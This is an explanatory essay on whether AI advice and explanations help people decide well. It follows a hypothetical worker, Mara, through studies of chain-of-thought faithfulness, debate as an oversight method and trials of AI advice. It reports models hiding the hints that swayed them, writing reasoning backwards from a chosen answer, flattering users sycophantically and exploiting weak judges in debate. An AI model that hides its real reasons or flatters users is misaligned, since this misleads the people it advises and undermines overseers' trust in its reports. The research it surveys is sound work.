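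An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and helpful if it makes readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It can be faithful without being helpful, or the reverse. A chatbot might accurately report that it relied on Mara's salary figures, even though it had misread them. Or it might guess the answer to a maths problem and then write a valid proof, which would help anyone able to check it even though the proof played no part in the guess.

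### Whether the reasons produced the answer

Researchers often test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently affected it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a version of this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so Mara shouldn't take a thorough-looking explanation as a sign of candour.

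Both of those models are now old. Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 models that anyone can download, and their rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. On average, they acknowledged a suggestion from an expert 54% of the time and a reminder of their own earlier answer 36% of the time. These rates are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

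Users may see even less than these figures suggest, since many products hide the full reasoning and show only the answer or a summary. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55% of them, ranging from 20% to 95% depending on the model, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source", which can miss paraphrases or count unrelated uses, but these errors probably don't explain such a large gap.

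A model can also build its reasoning backwards. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem given with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a normal solution, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from 4 and chosen an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce it.

Written reasoning seems more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found something similar by predicting two models' final answers from their internal activity. On easy recall questions, they could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On hard questions with several steps, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. Mara's question is hard for her, but a model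 can recommend leaving a job without working through any steps, so it could easily settle on its advice first and write the reasons afterward.

### Changing the facts to test an explanation

A faithful explanation should predict what the model would do if the facts were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that uses this idea to investigate odd behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a short piece of code that picks a random number and has two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma wrongly treated these inputs as the limits of the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had evidently caused it.

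Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped an AI investigator predict such changes better than it could from the conversation alone. Changing the question and asking again is more reliable, and an ordinary user can do it.

Suppose the chatbot tells Mara that she should leave because her employer's finances are shaky. She can start ten new conversations with the same description, except that the finances are sound. If it still recommends leaving in nine of them, the finances weren't essential to its advice, although they might have been one of several sufficient reasons. She could also remove the sentence complaining about her manager. If the advice then changes to staying, it depended on her complaint, whatever reasons the chatbot gave.

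### Whether explanations help people spot errors

Even a faithful explanation may not help Mara notice that an answer is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high-school graduates and problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each kind of explanation:

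| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones. Arguments on both sides were the most promising, because they helped people judge both right and wrong answers. However, each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so gaps of several points could be due to chance.

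None of the explanations helped much. Participants judged 54% of the answers correctly with no explanation and at most 60% with one, when guessing would have got 50%. If an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a reader accepts or rejects its answers at the rates in the table's last row, she will be right about 66% of the time. She would be right 90% of the time if she accepted every answer. People who knew that the AI was usually right would presumably reject fewer answers, but the example shows how much accuracy people can lose by overruling a good source because its explanation was unconvincing.

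People were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them. When participants said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They gave the best ratings to the one-sided arguments, which came from a different model than the one that produced the answers.

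*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* goes further and recommends discouraging chatbots from giving users reasons for their answers. The paper argues for its account of deference but reports no experiment of its own, and it concedes that showing users reasoning doesn't necessarily make them more deferential.

In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its errors. This is fairly direct evidence that explanations can mislead people who know little about a subject. The paper also notes that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check a source. This is weaker evidence, because many of those searches may not have been worth checking.

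### Good reasons, absurd reasons and none

People do reject some bad reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 663 people in Britain advice about everyday moral dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell your uncle an old laptop for $200 and then find you could get $300 online. The AI always recommended the selfish choice. Some participants saw sensible reasons for it, some saw only a neutral restatement of the situation, and some saw absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

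Advice without reasons moved people's judgements about 7 points towards the selfish choice on a 100-point scale. Adding sensible reasons made no significant difference, but absurd reasons moved judgements about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious faults and defer to it if they find none. The sensible reasons may also have added little because everyone already knows why $300 is better than $200.

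An earlier experiment in the same paper gives more reason to doubt that people will learn from an AI's track record. Participants who had just seen the AI give poor, irrelevant answers rated it less trustworthy, but its next piece of advice influenced them as much as it influenced participants who had seen good answers.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, likewise found that people followed advice no more readily when it came with an argument. The later version of their paper, *Justification optional*, which reports 1,269 participants, found the same pattern when people believed the adviser was human. People may therefore treat all moral advice this way, perhaps because any recommendation offers a way out of an uncomfortable choice.

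### When persuasion and accuracy part

False arguments can be very convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that methods for making chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues write in *Tailored to you* (2026) that how developers trained and instructed the models in the *Levers* study mattered more than tailoring arguments to each person. A developer could therefore make a chatbot's advice more convincing without making it better.

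In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems that argued for false claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. With people who had little confidence, they were as persuasive about false claims as about true ones. In a comparison of human and AI persuaders, only the humans were significantly more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for falsehoods, perhaps because people find it hard to defend something they know is false. Mara is most likely to ask for advice when she is unsure, which is when an argument's persuasiveness is least useful for judging whether it is true.

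### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

A reader who can't find the flaw in an argument might recognise it if someone pointed it out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story, and the researchers assigned one the right answer and the other a wrong one. In each of three rounds, the copies wrote up to 150 words each at the same time, after reading any earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The judge then read the whole exchange and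 chose an answer.

Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate. AI judges were right 48% of the time without help, 54% with a single adviser and 76% after a debate. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges did better after debates but worse with a single adviser, presumably because in a debate the side defending the right answer also argued better.

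Comparing debate with a single adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak test, though. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of a similar set of questions correctly when it could read the story itself, so a person who asked it for its answer might have done as well as the people who judged debates. Debate is more useful when people can't assume the AI will give its honest best answer.

Verified quotations also gave the judges evidence they could rely on. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later study found debate didn't consistently beat a judge working alone when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

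Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with no text hidden from the human judges. They chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The share of judges who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve with a single adviser.

The gain is encouraging, but 57.6% is only a little better than chance. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. Several of the AI models used as judges were right at least 84% of the time before they read any debate. People would probably have done much better by asking one of those models for its opinion than by reading the arguments.

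Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for AI judges that score a stronger model's answers. It also cites a 2025 study of four oversight methods in which debate did best, but every method worked less well as the system being overseen grew stronger.

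### What debate assumes

Debate depends mainly on the assumption that a flaw in a false argument is easier to expose than to hide. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who couldn't check all 100 might still be able to check one, so the honest debater only has to point to the bad step. This fails if the honest debater can't find it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making an argument so tangled that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't show where the argument goes wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

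Khan's experiment supports the assumption for short stories with verified quotations, because debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer. Carro's experiment gives some reason to doubt it. When groups of seven copies of the same AI model discussed a debate they had read, copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In groups of different models the pattern reversed, and those in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

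The judge must also be hard to fool. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters to persuade a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on math problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Mara can hold a simple debate by asking the model for the best case for leaving and the best case for staying. This may remind her of something she had overlooked. But the model would write both cases from her account, so neither would mention a fact she had left out. One case might sound better because that choice is right, or merely because it is easier to defend in a few paragraphs.

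### Reasons that a reader can check

A reason is evidence for an answer only if it would be less likely to survive checking if the answer were wrong. Goldman's use of Bayes' rule applies here too:

odds after checking = odds before × P(reason passes if answer is right) / P(reason passes if answer is wrong)

Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. Palod's participants accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones when they read arguments on both sides. Their approval therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which raises the probability to 85%. Now suppose the answer depends on a calculation, and a reader who checks it accepts 95% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones (invented figures). That reader's approval raises the odds to 38 to 1, or about 97%.

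A formal proof is the best support for an AI's answer, because a computer can check every step regardless of who wrote it or why. A program that calculates the answer is nearly as good because anyone can rerun it, but someone still has to check that it calculates the right thing. A cited source is useful if the reader opens it and finds that it supports the claim. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

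Most real advice mixes reasons that people can check with reasons they can't. Suppose the clinic's system rates a man as able to wait because his pulse is 70 and he has no chest pain. A nurse can take his pulse and ask him about pain, and if his pulse is 130, she should disregard the rating. But even if both facts are right, only the records of similar patients can show her whether a man like him can safely wait.

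Mara can look up what her pension scheme pays people who leave early and redo the chatbot's sum. If the chatbot adds that she would regret staying, she has nothing to check that against and can only ask herself whether it sounds true.

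## Trials that follow people after they receive AI advice

Mara can't check a claim that she would regret staying in her job, but researchers can give advice to many people and then measure how they fare. Trials that do this come closest to Raz's comparison, but there are still few of them, and most compare AI advice with something other than what people would have done without it.

### Advice about health, work and relationships

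The trial closest to Mara's situation comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the British population, for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine kinds of 20-minute conversation with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

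In eight of the nine groups, GPT-4o discussed the person's chosen topic. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps or general advice, and whether they included the person's answers and background. In the ninth group, people chatted about their hobbies. Everyone filled in questionnaires before and after the conversation, and about 95% filled them in again two to three weeks later.

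By then, 75.6% of the people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice. The share was 77.7% when GPT-4o had their personal information and 73.6% when it didn't. People who discussed careers followed advice less often (64.8%) than people who discussed health (73.0%). Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, and people followed consequential or hard-to-reverse advice about as often as trivial advice.

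These figures are self-reported. In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's advice. GPT-4o made suggestions in those conversations too, and trying a new recipe is presumably easier than confronting a manager. Some people may also have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted that answer.

Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. Two to three weeks later the gap was 0.02, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true of suggestions about hobbies. Perhaps people who act on suggestions were already readier to change their lives in some way.

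The trial also found little sign of harm. About 6–8% of people in each group got noticeably worse on short tests for depression and anxiety, whatever they had talked about. But a second AI model screened GPT-4o's messages and blocked any that looked harmful. Without it, 22 people would have received at least one potentially harmful message, so the result may not hold for a chatbot without such a filter.

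### What a chat about hobbies leaves out

Scores like this one usually have a standard deviation of about 1, and the data make it unlikely that advice raised the average by more than about 0.04 compared with a hobby chat. Even if all of that benefit went to the people who followed the advice, they would have gained only about 0.05 each. A few weeks after one conversation with GPT-4o about a personal problem, people don't seem to feel better on average than they would after a chat about a hobby.

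A few people could still have benefited a lot even with an average this small. Suppose one person in 20 faced a decision in which good advice mattered, and each of them gained half a standard deviation. The average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations, too little for the trial to detect. The trial could equally have missed serious harm to a few people.

The follow-up was also very short for a decision like Mara's. If she resigned the day after the conversation, she might still be working out her notice when the second questionnaire arrived. In Levitt's coin-toss study, the benefit of big changes became clear only at six months.

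Well-being is also a rough measure of whether people acted well on their reasons. A man who takes advice to move in with his sick father may sleep badly and worry more, and his questionnaire scores would then make the decision look like a failure even if it was what he had most reason to do.

The trial's most important gap is that it has no comparison group that dealt with the same kind of problem unaided, so we can't tell from it whether people decided better or worse with GPT-4o than they would have without it. People in the hobby group had also chosen a topic and answered questions about it, so many of them presumably had problems of their own, but the researchers didn't ask what they did about those problems. The trial also tested one conversation with a model that is now old, whereas Mara has talked to hers for a year.

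### What happens when people keep coming back

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied repeated use by having 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long survey the person had filled in, and a third's had only the current conversation.

Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to most of these changes. After the first conversation, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to take the advice than the third group, though the gap later narrowed. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. This makes it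 harder to generalise from Luettgau and colleagues' finding that people follow personalised advice more often.

Akbulut and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's relationships improved, so the study can't show that the advice was good, but it does raise a problem for Raz's comparison. By the end, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable than before about asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while people in the survey group weren't. The study had no group without a chatbot, so something else, such as answering the same questions twice, could explain part of the decline. But suppose Mara stops confiding in her sister because the chatbot is always available. Her decisions without the chatbot will probably get worse, and the chatbot will become the better judge even if its advice hasn't improved.

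### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet shops. In 2023, the researchers gave a random half access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The others got a written business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used, since only one owner mentioned it when describing recent changes. The researchers then asked the owners about revenue and profit four times over two months.

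On average, the assistant had no clear effect. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, reports that the assistant made businesses that had been doing poorly do nearly 10% worse, and may have made those that had been doing well do over 15% better. The estimated loss is more certain than the gain.

The two kinds of owner asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on them differently. Weaker owners with the assistant were more likely than weaker owners without it to mention discounts or advertising, which can cost more than they bring in. Stronger owners picked suggestions that suited their business. One found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in his internet café. This explanation is tentative because it rests on the owners'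 short descriptions of what they had changed. Advertising can also take more than two months to pay off, so some of the losses may have been temporary.

The assistant usually answered a question with three to five suggestions, and the average owner received about two dozen in all, so owners still had to choose and couldn't simply defer. A long list of options may be of little use to somebody who is bad at choosing. The trial therefore leaves open whether the weaker owners would have done better if GPT-4 had told each of them to do one particular thing. In Raz's terms, they might be expected to gain the most from deferring, since they had the most room to improve.

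Mara's chatbot gave her a single recommendation. If it had given her twelve ideas for improving her working life, her results would have depended much more on her own judgement.

### Fewer errors, but not clearly healthier patients

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool much closer to the one the clinic's managers are considering. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship. As an officer types, a program called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, which looks for mistakes. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers optional advice. If a red alert appears, the officer has to read it before continuing.

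*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed records from the visits and found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

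A later trial was independent of OpenAI's researchers, though some of its authors still worked at Penda. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which experts judged from what had happened to each patient.

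Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, but the mix of clinics differed greatly between the groups. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The data were still consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the researchers couldn't conclude that the tool helped.

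As in the earlier study, the officers' records improved. Reviewers who read the notes from 2,000 visits more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. Some of this improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care, because the tool prompted officers to fix the same notes that the reviewers later graded. Most primary care patients recover whatever the officer does, and a wrong prescription for a mild infection counts as an error even if the patient soon recovers.

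The trial might also miss some benefits because they appear too late. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and the tool helped her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. If she had sent the child home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no failure.

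Officers also followed much of the advice only in part or not at all. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 19.5% in full and another 57.3% in part. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Like the physicians in Chanda's experiment who rejected right answers, these officers may have benefited less from the AI than they could have. The trial tested the effect of making the tool available. It did not test whether patients would have done better or worse if officers had always followed its advice.

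For the clinic's managers, this is fairly good evidence that a similar tool could reduce errors, but much weaker evidence that it would make their patients healthier. They couldn't settle the second question alone. If the tool cut treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, about the size of the effect that Agweyu and colleagues estimated, a trial would need 10,800 patients in each group, based on the formula for comparing two success rates. At 40 patients a day, enrolling them would take about a year and a half, and longer if the managers randomised nurses instead of patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial measuring rarer events, such as deaths, could need more than 100,000 patients.

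### How much depends on the alternative

In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress and gave a random half free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment for depression and anxiety. Over six months, women with access had better mental health than those without it, by 0.29 standard deviations, which is roughly the effect studies find for psychotherapy. They also slept better and missed less work. The benefit lasted even though fewer than 10% were still using the app at the end, apparently because the women kept up habits they had learned from it.

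These women had more to gain than most of the British participants, and Mindsurf was built to treat distress. The comparison was also less demanding, because the other women had no app until the trial ended. The 0.29 therefore includes everything that came with getting the app, such as the exercises and the hope of feeling better. In the British trial, both groups talked to the same chatbot, so any benefit of a pleasant conversation alone would have cancelled out.

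In a smaller trial, Jörke, Genç and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2026) gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, either with an AI coach or with the same goals, charts and reminders but no AI. Both groups became more active, and the AI group showed no advantage, although its members enjoyed exercise more and felt more strongly that it was doing them good. If the researchers had compared the AI version only with no app, they might have attributed the reminders' effects to the AI coach. With so few people, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the AI.

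| Trial | Who used the AI | Compared with | Outcome | Followed for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | British adults | Chat about hobbies | Well-being | 2–3 weeks | No lasting difference |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Adults discussing relationships | Chatbot without personalisation | Attitudes to advice | 5 days | Few differences |
| Otis and colleagues | Kenyan business owners | Written guide | Revenue and profit | 2 months | Weaker businesses lost; stronger ones may have gained |
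| Korom and colleagues | Kenyan clinical officers | No AI tool | Errors; patients' recovery | Until a follow-up call | Fewer errors; no clear difference in recovery |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Kenyan clinical officers | No AI tool | Treatment failure | 14 days | No clear difference |
| Angelucci and colleagues | Distressed Mexican women | No app | Mental health | 6 months | Clear improvement |

None of these comparisons is quite the one Mara needs, because without the chatbot she would talk to her sister and her former colleague before deciding, rather than do nothing or chat about her hobbies.

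### A trial for someone like Mara

A recent experiment on charitable giving has better comparison groups. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize with a malaria charity if they won. Those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who discussed it with nobody. These differences could easily be due to chance. People rated the AI advisers as far more trustworthy than the human ones, but this had no detectable effect on what they gave.

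The experiment can't show who chose better, since no split is correct and nobody followed the participants afterwards. It does show why researchers need to record the advice people receive in conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When advising participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

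To test Raz's condition for people like Mara, researchers could recruit people who are thinking of leaving their jobs. Each participant would write down what she wants from her working life and which way she is leaning, then answer the chatbot's questions. The chatbot would produce a recommendation that nobody sees yet. The researchers would show the recommendation to a randomly chosen half of the participants, and the other half would decide with whatever help they normally get. After six months, two years and five years, the researchers would ask everyone how they were doing on the things they had said they wanted. They would also collect facts that depend less on mood, such as income and working hours.

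Keeping the recommendations sealed until after the random split would make the trial much smaller, because the researchers would know whom the chatbot disagreed with in both groups. Suppose the chatbot disagrees with 30% of people about what they should do, seeing its advice changes the minds of half of them, and those who change their minds gain half a standard deviation. Across everyone, the average gain is only 0.075 standard deviations, and the formula for outcomes on a scale gives about 2,800 people per group, or 5,600 in all. Among the people the chatbot disagreed with, the average gain is 0.25 standard deviations, so about 250 per group are enough, and the researchers could find them by recruiting about 1,700 people.

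Many people in the second group would probably ask a chatbot anyway. If 40% of them got the same advice that way, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.15, and the researchers would have to recruit about 4,700 people. They could ask participants to avoid chatbots before deciding, but not everyone would comply.

Answering the chatbot's questions might also help people think, even if they never see its advice. Researchers could measure how much of the benefit came from the questions by adding a third group that has no contact with the chatbot.

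Mara would then know whether people generally did better after an AI recommended against their own inclination. The Kenyan business trial gives her a reason to want more than an average, because people who decide well and people who decide badly may not benefit equally. If the benefit differed between two equal halves of the participants by as much as the average benefit, the researchers would need about four times as many people to detect that difference as to detect the average benefit.

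## Ratings of AI advice, and questions of value that have no answer key

A trial like that would take five years, so researchers more often show people some advice and ask how good it seems. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 161 people, who typically spent 21 minutes each and were paid $8 an hour, or about $450 in total. Developers use similar judgements to train chatbots. People say which of two replies they prefer, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note that these judgements are cheap to collect and easy to train on, whereas measuring regret or progress towards a goal requires following up with people.

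A rating measures how advice seems to someone who has just read it. That person usually isn't the one with the problem, and never learns what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

### What readers prefer

Kumar and colleagues took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they gathered the reply with the most votes, another popular reply, and new replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Their raters included teachers, therapists and personal trainers. The researchers call them experts but admit that the word may not strictly apply.

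The raters didn't know who had written each reply, and they scored both models' replies above both human replies. The gap widened when they ranked the replies by how much good each would do over several months. They were only imagining those months, so the rankings don't measure actual outcomes. They also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on almost every measure, even though GPT-5 scored higher on general benchmarks.

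A follow-up with 49 raters suggests that presentation matters. The researchers had a language model fill gaps in the top Reddit replies while keeping the original message, which nearly tripled their average length, from 113 words to 317. In another version, the model made only the changes the first group of raters had asked for, and the length hardly changed. Raters then compared these with GPT-4o replies revised in the same two ways. For overall effectiveness, the long human replies ranked first and the human replies with the requested changes ranked last, though the long versions may also have contained better advice. When raters were asked about long-term benefit instead, the GPT-4o replies with gaps filled ranked first, so the ranking depended on the question.

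People also rate AI highly on moral questions. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral judgements by GPT-4 and by people, without knowing which was which, and rated GPT-4's higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style.

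In a harder test, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. The Decoder adds that the two did about equally well on nuance. But GPT-4o may have read some of Appiah's answers in training, because its training data covered part of the period the columns came from.

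Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this by giving the older GPT-4 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release, along with one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. People who compared GPT-4's answers with Appiah's preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. A panel of academics and clergy preferred them 55.5% of the time, but only 11 panelists made this comparison, so the true figure could be from about 34% to 75%.

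In a second experiment, people preferred the AI's advice in 47% of choices when labels showed who had written it, and in 54% without labels. Ratings therefore depend partly on what people think of the source, and also on their own moral views. A reader who thinks family loyalty excuses almost anything will prefer advice that agrees, whether or not it is right.

### Approval of bad advice

Sycophancy makes this problem worse, because a person who rates sycophantic advice is rating agreement with herself. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy as excessive agreement, flattery or validation. They found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of Reddit disputes where other users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51%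 of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people with the affirming chatbot ended up about one point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

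A developer choosing between these two chatbots by their ratings would have chosen the flattering one. Anderson and colleagues argue that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on such ratings, and cite the overly flattering updates that OpenAI has had to withdraw.

The experiments don't quite show that flattery led people to judge wrongly. In two of them, participants imagined being in disputes where Reddit users had found them at fault, so there was at least an outside verdict. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some participants were probably right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also didn't include a neutral chatbot or a group that used no chatbot, so the difference may come partly from the disapproving chatbot making people too ready to blame themselves.

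### Flattery that didn't entrench people

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include decisions made without a chatbot. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing or estimating a tax bill. After reading a task, they said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a similar chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

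The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. To find out whether this made people more extreme, the researchers measured:

polarisation = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot, whose considerations were 77% supportive, left the gap almost unchanged. So sycophancy did push people towards their first leanings, but something else outweighed that effect with the ordinary chatbot, probably the points the chatbot raised that people had overlooked. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups further apart.

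Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The apparent conflict with Cheng's results may arise because Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared some flattery with more. People may like a chatbot that is mildly supportive and dislike one that flatters them too much.

Moving away from a first inclination isn't always an improvement. Suppose two women each have $3. One is inclined to give a stranger $2.50, and the other 50 cents. After talking to the chatbot, they give $2.20 and 80 cents. If each had overlooked something, both may have chosen better. But if the first cares a great deal about strangers and the second can't afford her bus fare, both may have moved away from what they had most reason to do.

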